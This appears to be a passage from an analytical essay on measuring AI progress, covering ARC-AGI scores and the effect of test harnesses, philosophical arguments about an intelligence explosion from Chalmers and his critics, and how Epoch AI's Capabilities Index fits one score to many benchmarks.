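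ARC-AGI-1 lasted the longest of the ARC-AGI tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts that no system reached 20 per cent on it for five years. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5 per cent, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". In May 2025, ARC-AGI-2's designers tested a version of o3 that scored 53.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They treat anything below 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so scores on the new test effectively started at zero.

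The table gives percentage scores for selected models. It splits the ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness, the software that supplies a model's memory and instructions during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's maker designed.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
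|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
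| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Most of the others come from ARC Prize. Its summary table doesn't include the harness used for ARC-AGI-3, but it appears to list each model's best run, which is why Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent is in the last column. The newest Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

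ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have models at 98.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 is close to that point. OpenAI's best score on it rose by about 90 points between May 2025 and July 2026, then by 3.3 points over the next four months. That slowdown is not evidence about the pace of AI progress, because fewer than eight points were left to gain.

### The same model on two harnesses

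OpenAI became suspicious of the official harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

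According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing results from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which it regards as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions and lets each model select which notes to keep, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it.

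GPT-6 Astra's best run on the Standard harness scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,098, whereas its best adapter run scored 99.9 per cent and cost $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness.

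A fairer comparison still shows a large improvement. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about eight weeks, a gain of about 55 points. With the company's own memory features, it rose from 38.3 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of about 62 points, although the lower score comes from the public games and the higher one from games that ARC Prize keeps private. A better harness therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the score grew about eightfold on the Standard harness and less than threefold with OpenAI's features, so an estimate of the growth rate would depend heavily on which pair of scores was used.

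The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but trails it by two points on what seem to be the adapter runs. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. If that result holds on games the company's engineers had never seen, Claude Opus 5, a model from July, could already do nearly everything that made headlines in September.

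Around the time Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, the foundation rewrote the Standard harness's prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to the posts in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Some of the rise in scores since March may therefore come from the new prompt.

Gains from a better harness are still real. An intelligence explosion could come partly from better code around the models, and AI systems can write such code. In a harness that let it run programs, Astra built its own map readers, search algorithms and planners for individual games. However, OpenAI was already using both memory settings in its products when it tested Sol in July, so part of the jump on the leaderboard in September reflects a change in how ARC Prize tested models rather than a new AI ability.

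### Faster learning or better preparation

ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what the leading models can do. Its strongest evidence is that, in the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to win. It also found that Astra wrote compact notes in its own algebra to track objects and planned moves, which looks more like modelling the game than trying buttons at random.

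The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, saying that people may look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, and that "it might be about this model" (from Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He was launching the product, so his remark adds little to the evidence from the scores.

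A model can need few actions in a new game without learning efficiently in Chollet's sense, because his formula also divides by priors. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need few actions, like system B with its built-in knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and every leading language model has vastly more. The tests can therefore show that a model handles unfamiliar games well, but not how much of that ability comes from what it already knew.

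AI companies pay attention to these tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four of them published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025, and it warns of new forms of contamination, in which test material gets into training. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training the model on similar games of its own. There is no public evidence of how much of Astra's gain came from such training.

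Specialisation can also take narrow systems far on these tests. A network with 7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, for a few thousandths of a cent per task. At the end of 2025 the best entry in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24 per cent. A year later, Faisal reports, the winner scored 91.25 per cent. None of these small systems could run a research project, but a monitor who saw only their scores might think they had overtaken the 2025 version of o3 in general ability.

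Astra needed less experience than people but cost far more to run, and Chollet's formula does not include monetary cost. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game, if it covered the 55 games that the foundation has used for such tests. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

A sudden jump in scores can also come from steady improvement. Suppose a model must get ten things right in a row to win a level. If it gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it wins about 11 per cent of its attempts. It wins 35 per cent if that reliability rises to 90 per cent, and 90 per cent if it rises to 99 per cent. ARC Prize saw a similar threshold in the games, where leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules, and otherwise make almost no progress. A jump from 8 to 63 per cent may therefore mean that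 many levels became winnable at about the same time.

Each ARC-AGI test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from noise to 92.5 per cent in 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. Months are a proper unit, but the tests did not all require the same amount of progress. The designers set each new test just beyond what AI could do at the time, and companies that ignored ARC-AGI-1 in its early years were competing on the later versions. We would therefore expect shorter lifespans if progress sped up, but also if more people tried harder on tests that started closer to the frontier.

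To separate these explanations, researchers could rerun the March 2026 models on today's harnesses, which would show how much of the rise came from changes in the models. Testing new models on games of a quite different type would show whether their skill carries over. If the same models also improved abruptly at unrelated work, special training for ARC-AGI would be a less likely explanation.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Such a test would bring the series closer to measuring the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion.

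## Chalmers's version of the argument, which needs no measure of intelligence

Some critics doubt that any collection of test scores, from ARC-AGI or elsewhere, could measure intelligence. If they are right, it is unclear what would be growing in an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) avoided this problem by restating Good's argument in terms of the growth of one specific ability, such as the ability to design AI systems.

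### Intelligence as a collection of abilities

The economist Robin Hanson made the objection through a parody in 2011, describing a "betterness explosion" in which someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to make everything better. Nobody expects this to happen, because better cars and better cups of tea have little in common. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" may also be a name for many separate abilities, which engineers would have to improve one at a time. One critic replied that the comparison is unfair because many mental abilities might share a mechanism, while cars and tea obviously don't. The answer depends on how minds work, so we can't settle it by thinking about the word "intelligence".

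Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in much more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments, but there are a great many kinds of both, and no natural way to list or weight them. Suppose a "Model X" sorts all mental work into types of task, weights each type, and deducts marks from any system that fails badly at an important one. It might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

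They also doubt that the scores reflect any single thing that such a composite could approximate. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought and much of what AI researchers have worked on. IQ tests don't help, because at best they correlate with broader abilities in one species.

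Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns people don't show. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If all intelligences lay on a single line, one such mistake would place the classifier far below us. They think it reveals only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. They also think an excellent result on one kind of test is weak evidence about a system's other abilities.

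They apply this to the intelligence explosion. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence has time on one axis and intelligence on the other, so if systems can't be ranked in a single line, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

This is a strong case against a precise score, but it leaves room for rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. The choice of weights matters while capability is still uneven, but not when nearly every set of weights gives the same answer, as it would for Good's machine.

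### Growth by orders of magnitude

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists, but objects to how much of it machines are supposed to gain. Some proponents want a machine at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

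Thorstad uses computer chips to show how odd such figures are. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. Thorstad thinks many readers will find this implausible. He thinks anyone who believes it should explain which sense of "intelligence" makes it true, and why having a lot of intelligence in that sense would make a machine powerful or good at designing other machines. He suggests Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency as one possible definition.

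Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. His examples include chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But "linear" depends on the scale here too. Chess and Go players are commonly compared by Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each time, so its progress can reasonably be described either way.

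This weakens his evidence that intelligence grows slowly, but it supports his demand for a definition.

Thorstad's remaining arguments are about whether fast growth would last. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Like Chollet, he expects bottlenecks, and he argues that discoveries tend to become harder to make. These arguments apply to any quantity that might explode, so replacing intelligence with something else doesn't answer them.

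### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers first gives the argument in terms of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

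The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. That won't satisfy someone who thinks there is no such measure, so he gives a second version that doesn't need one.

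The second version replaces intelligence with two capacities, which Chalmers calls G and H. The first premise is that G amplifies itself, meaning that we can create a system with more G than we have, and that any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G it can give to a successor. The second premise is that H, some capacity we care about, rises with G. If both premises hold and nothing interferes, both G and H explode. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and a specific kind of reasoning as a possible H. The original argument is the special case in which intelligence is both G and H.

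Suppose that G is the ability to design AI systems, that human designers have a G of 1, and that the best system they can design has a G of 1.1. That system has 10 per cent more G than its designers, so it can design one with at least 10 per cent more G than itself, or at least 1.21. The next reaches 1.33. At this rate, G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. If each generation instead has twice the G of the one before, this takes seven generations.

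The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If the first generation gains 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the systems never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the human level. Chalmers thinks that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to a self-amplifying capacity, though he doubts that they would prevent an explosion.

A critic could accept this calculation and still deny that intelligence exists. The calculation also avoids Hanson's parody, because designing AI systems is a particular activity and "betterness" isn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the problem of weighting every possible goal, but here only the goals involved in AI design need weights. Chollet's appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, since G doesn't have to help with all possible problems.

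But an argument of this form can be applied to other capacities with absurd results. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gives an example he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. We need evidence that AI design differs in this respect before we believe in an AI explosion.

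Chalmers had little evidence for this premise in 2010. His main example was that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It also isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, so the example doesn't show one generation passing on more design ability to the next. I think both objections to the example are right, but they leave open whether the premise is true of current AI systems, whose design skill researchers can now test.

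### What still has to be measured

Chalmers's second version of the argument doesn't need a measure of intelligence, but it still needs a scale for G, because its first premise is about proportions. Suppose four successive systems have a G of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each system after the first has twice the G of its designer, so the premise holds. If we replace each value of G with 3 − 2/G, the systems stay in the same order, but the values become 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.75. G still doubles at the first step, but it rises by only a quarter at the second and a tenth at the third, so the premise fails. Chalmers strictly requires only that the numbers put the systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might ask for more. The premise has no definite meaning without a stricter requirement.

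This is still an easier problem than measuring intelligence, because some results of AI design, such as savings in computing, already have units.

Progress in the argument is also measured in generations, which could be any length. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, and he justifies even that by adding the assumption that the machines will run on much faster hardware than our brains. If every generation took ten years, seven doublings of G would take 70 years. Both of Chalmers's premises could hold throughout, but there would be no explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

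Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" as a separate possibility. Suppose the first generation takes two years and every new system works twice as fast as the one before. The second generation then takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total stays under four years however many generations follow. Physical limits would end the process before the four years were up, but the example shows that an observer would look for shrinking intervals between systems that each improve on the last by a similar proportion. Release dates are only a rough guide to those intervals, because companies decide when to release a model and how large an improvement deserves a new name.

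### Better AI design without better biology

The second premise, that other capacities rise with G, can fail while the first holds. Suppose each generation of AI systems is twice as good as the last at designing AI, but hardly any better at laboratory biology (experiments on living cells). People score 1 on both. The table shows two ways the systems' skill at biology might lag. In one, it improves by 1 per cent a generation. In the other, each gain is half the previous one, so the score approaches a ceiling of 1.2.

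| Generation | AI design | Biology, rising 1% a generation | Biology, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 70 | about 10²¹ | 2.01 | 1.20 |

After ten generations, the systems are about a thousand times better than people at designing AI but only 10 or 20 per cent better at biology. An explosion has taken place, but it affects only AI research and whatever improves along with it, perhaps software and some mathematics. New medicines would still arrive at roughly the old pace, insofar as laboratory work sets that pace.

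In Chalmers's formal statement, the second premise requires that for any level of H there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it. Biology fails this requirement if it has a ceiling, but meets it if it improves by 1 per cent a generation, because it will eventually pass any given level. At that rate it takes 70 generations to double, and by then AI design has improved by a factor of more than a billion trillion. The premise can therefore be true even if the explosion makes almost no practical difference to biology.

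Jagged capability causes a different problem here than it did for Good's argument. If a system is weak in biology, it is hard to say whether it is more intelligent than a person. In the example, the same weakness doesn't slow the feedback loop, because a system can design its successor without doing any biology. It affects only how far the consequences spread. Chalmers calls this a "correlation obstacle", and mentions that programming ability might explode without a matching improvement in solving scientific or social problems.

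However, AI design requires several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments and working out why a training run failed. If systems improve at writing code but not at the others, jaggedness can slow the loop. Chalmers allows for cases in which two capacities amplify each other, so G need not be a single skill.

Chalmers answers the correlation obstacle by arguing that G can lead to H indirectly, through the ability to create systems that have H. His example is happiness. There is little reason to expect a better designer to be happier, but it might well be better at designing happy systems. Similarly, an AI that is clumsy in the laboratory might design a robot that is skilled there. This would widen the effects of an explosion considerably, if the designers chose to build such robots. It wouldn't shorten delays that come from the biology itself, such as the time cells take to grow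 or patients take to recover.

Anyone tracking an explosion would therefore need one measure of the ability to design AI, to detect the explosion, and separate measures of the abilities that determine its consequences. People would have to choose those abilities, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that human concerns will distort any measure humans devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. That is a good answer for H, which we choose because we care about it. It is less relevant to G, because what matters there is whether the ability improves the next system, regardless of what people value.

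### How closely abilities move together

Scott Alexander (2023) defends the ordinary word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He thinks concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and almost any other test of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but we still use the word "strength". Likewise, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler even if we can't say whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

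Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between people's scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test. With that correlation, people two standard deviations above average in mathematics would typically be roughly 1.4 above average in verbal ability. The correlation between grip strength in people's two hands is barely higher, at 0.76. He adds that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both parts of the test, and that larger networks with more training data generally do better at a wide variety of tasks.

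This supports Chalmers's second premise as well as the use of the word "intelligence". If AI systems improve mainly by getting larger and training on more data, systems that get better at designing AI should also get better at other tasks. But if developers train them specifically on examples of AI design, there is less reason to expect their other abilities to improve. The history of the early GPT models doesn't show which of these would happen in an explosion, because AI systems might choose whichever method produced their successors fastest.

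A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong post that criticises Alexander's essay, points out that human abilities correlate partly because all human brains have roughly the same architecture. AI systems needn't share an architecture, and the commenter thinks they have no common factor of general intelligence apart from the raw amount of computation, which the commenter admits is "a huge caveat". On this view, treating intelligence as a bundle of capacities makes the argument for an explosion only "slightly weaker". The example of biology suggests that how much weaker it becomes depends on which consequences we have in mind.

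Alexander argues that a feedback loop doesn't require an exact concept, using the example of a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Someone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. We can follow this story without a unit of strength. It contains only one round of improvement, though, and a lasting explosion would require a series of boxes, each giving enough strength to open the next. Alexander says his argument suggests only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

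A loose concept of intelligence is also less useful for tracking an explosion than for imagining one, because successive models are usually much closer in ability than GPT-2 and GPT-4. An observer who waited for a gap large enough for everyone to agree on might not notice an explosion until most of it was over.

### Groups of people and machines

In a 2026 article in *Science*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas extend Hanson's objection by treating intelligence as plural and social. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and it may also be spread across many people and machines, in which case a score for any one person or machine leaves something out.

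Some commentators on Chalmers's article complained that it neglected bodies and culture. Chalmers answered that the argument applies equally well to an AI with a robot body and other intelligent systems around it. G could therefore be the ability of a whole company, including its staff and AI systems, to design the next generation of AI.

That would change what researchers have to measure, because most tests examine one model at a time. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model, and half of their work duplicates what other copies have done. If the company eliminates the duplication, its AI systems do twice as much useful research, while the model's test scores stay the same.

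## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one number fitted to many benchmarks

Even tests of single models, such as the ARC-AGI series, saturate too quickly to show a long trend, and nothing links the scores on an old benchmark to those on its successor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to link them. The index gives each model one score, fitted statistically to its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists tracking longer-term trends among the index's key features.

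Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

### From test scores to one scale

The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model has a capability and every benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

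expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, which traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the index for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

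A computer program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best match the actual scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

Suppose models A, B and C came out a year apart. A scores 50 per cent on an old benchmark. B scores 90 per cent on the old benchmark and 10 per cent on a new one. C scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark and has never taken the old one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's capability equals the old benchmark's difficulty, and B's 90 per cent puts it 2.2 units higher. B's 10 per cent puts it 2.2 units below the new benchmark's difficulty, which C's capability equals. C is therefore 4.4 units above A, although the two never took the same test.

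The units are arbitrary. If we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or added 10 to every capability and difficulty, the expected benchmark scores would stay the same. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. If A and B were those two models, 2.2 units would equal 20 points, and C would score 170.

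This result assumes that the new benchmark's slope is 1. Our three models provide no evidence about that, but a fourth model that was scored on both benchmarks would. Suppose it scores 95 per cent on the old benchmark, slightly more than B. The table shows how its score on the new benchmark would change our view of C.

| Slope of the new benchmark | Fourth model's score on it | C's place on the index | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
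|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 190 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 19% | 170 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 33% | 160 | 20 | 10 |

The pace of progress doubled in the second year if the fourth model gets 14 questions in a hundred right, but stayed the same if it gets 19 right. Epoch has far more data, and it publishes a 90 per cent uncertainty interval around each score. But overlaps are scarcest on the newest benchmarks, which matter most for judging current progress. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most models tested on them scored close to zero.

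### How closely benchmarks agree

A single score for each model makes sense only if different benchmarks rank the models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (Epoch also gives the number as 15), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

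The index also predicts individual results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the predicted scores accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in the actual ones.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and a single general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. In tests of people, a general factor typically accounts for less, 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

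### What a single score leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one main dimension captured about half the variance in its data. A second dimension, found in the remaining variance, was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on this second dimension are good at long computer tasks, such as office work or operating software, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics for their overall level. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

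The index's errors show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. In an early table from Epoch AI, Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 and GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 144.1. GPT-5 mini did better on two mathematics benchmarks. That ranking could mislead someone choosing a model to write research code.

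Tasks that are easy for people but hard for models cause more trouble. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done the opposite. On a single scale, one of the two must be harder for everyone, so the scale can't fit both people and models.

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch replaced the single score with four abilities and included groups of people among the test-takers. They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most on each:

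| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, research mathematics | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks that require many steps | About level with skilled generalists |
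| Legacy question-answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the latest models |

The version with four axes was much better than a single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back. Its results also suggested that progress might be accelerating only on agentic tasks, a trend that a single index would blend with slower ones elsewhere.

But four numbers are harder to estimate than one. The researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. They had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. Assuming regular improvement is also awkward in a tool meant to detect irregular improvement,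 although strong data can override the assumption.

Researchers have not settled how many abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one analysis found three factors and another found only one, and it attributes such conflicts partly to a lack of variety in the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that the three-factor analysis used just 29 models and fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

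A compromise is to keep a general ability and add several narrower ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a system to the answers of 65 models on 163 tasks. Given a new model's answers to only 16 questions, the system predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and it did better than a system with one ability. However, the main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate the frontier.

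### Correlation without a single capacity

Scores on different benchmarks could correlate because newer models tend to do better on all of them. Shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests that cover a long period.

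Later models have generally had more computing power and more data of every kind. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that scores were most strongly related to a model's size and release date. It reports that the training text for leading open models grew from 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA to about 15 trillion for later models. The larger collection presumably contains more law, chemistry and computer code, so scores in all three could rise together even if each depended on a separate ability.

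Researchers can test part of this explanation by removing the effect of release date, which is like comparing children of the same age. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by one component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The study had set in advance how large a drop would support its hypothesis. The drop was too small in the main analysis but large enough in one that treated each base model as a single unit.

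The same study then looked at 58 models whose training computation was known. Adjusting for release date alone lowered the main factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3, so adding computation didn't explain any more of the correlation between benchmarks. Release date accounts for some of that correlation, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

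Even the remaining correlation needn't come from a single ability. In its article on Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. A rich company's models would then do well at law, chemistry and coding because the company could afford good training in all three.

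There is evidence for both. Early large language models learned from fairly unselected web text and beat programs that engineers had built for particular language tasks, as we would expect in the deep world. On the other side, developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divided test results into eight skills and found that fairly small models whose training closely matched the skill did best on seven of them. The study included few very large models, so it may have underestimated the benefits of size.

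The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. One component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later models. He connects the decline to the arrival of reasoning models. But the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and he treats the last figure as only suggestive. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which reduces the differences between models and can weaken correlations by itself.

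In a deep world, an intelligence explosion would raise nearly every benchmark score, and therefore the index. In a contingent world, the gains could be limited to AI research.

Suppose the best model scores 167 on the index, and a tenth of the benchmarks involve AI research. Its successor performs like a model with a score of 200 on that tenth and doesn't improve on the rest. A simple average would put the successor at about 170, and the index, though not a simple average, would dilute the improvement in a similar way. At the recent pace, a three-point rise takes less than three months, while the 33-point rise in research ability would take more than two years. The index could therefore show ordinary progress even when the ability that drives the explosion has jumped.

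Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. If the software index began to rise faster than the general index, that would be a useful but incomplete warning, since AI research takes more than writing code.

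### The frontier since GPT-4

The table shows Epoch's scores for four leading models. The last column divides each gain by the time since the model in the row above.

| Date | Model | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 9 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 12 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 16 |

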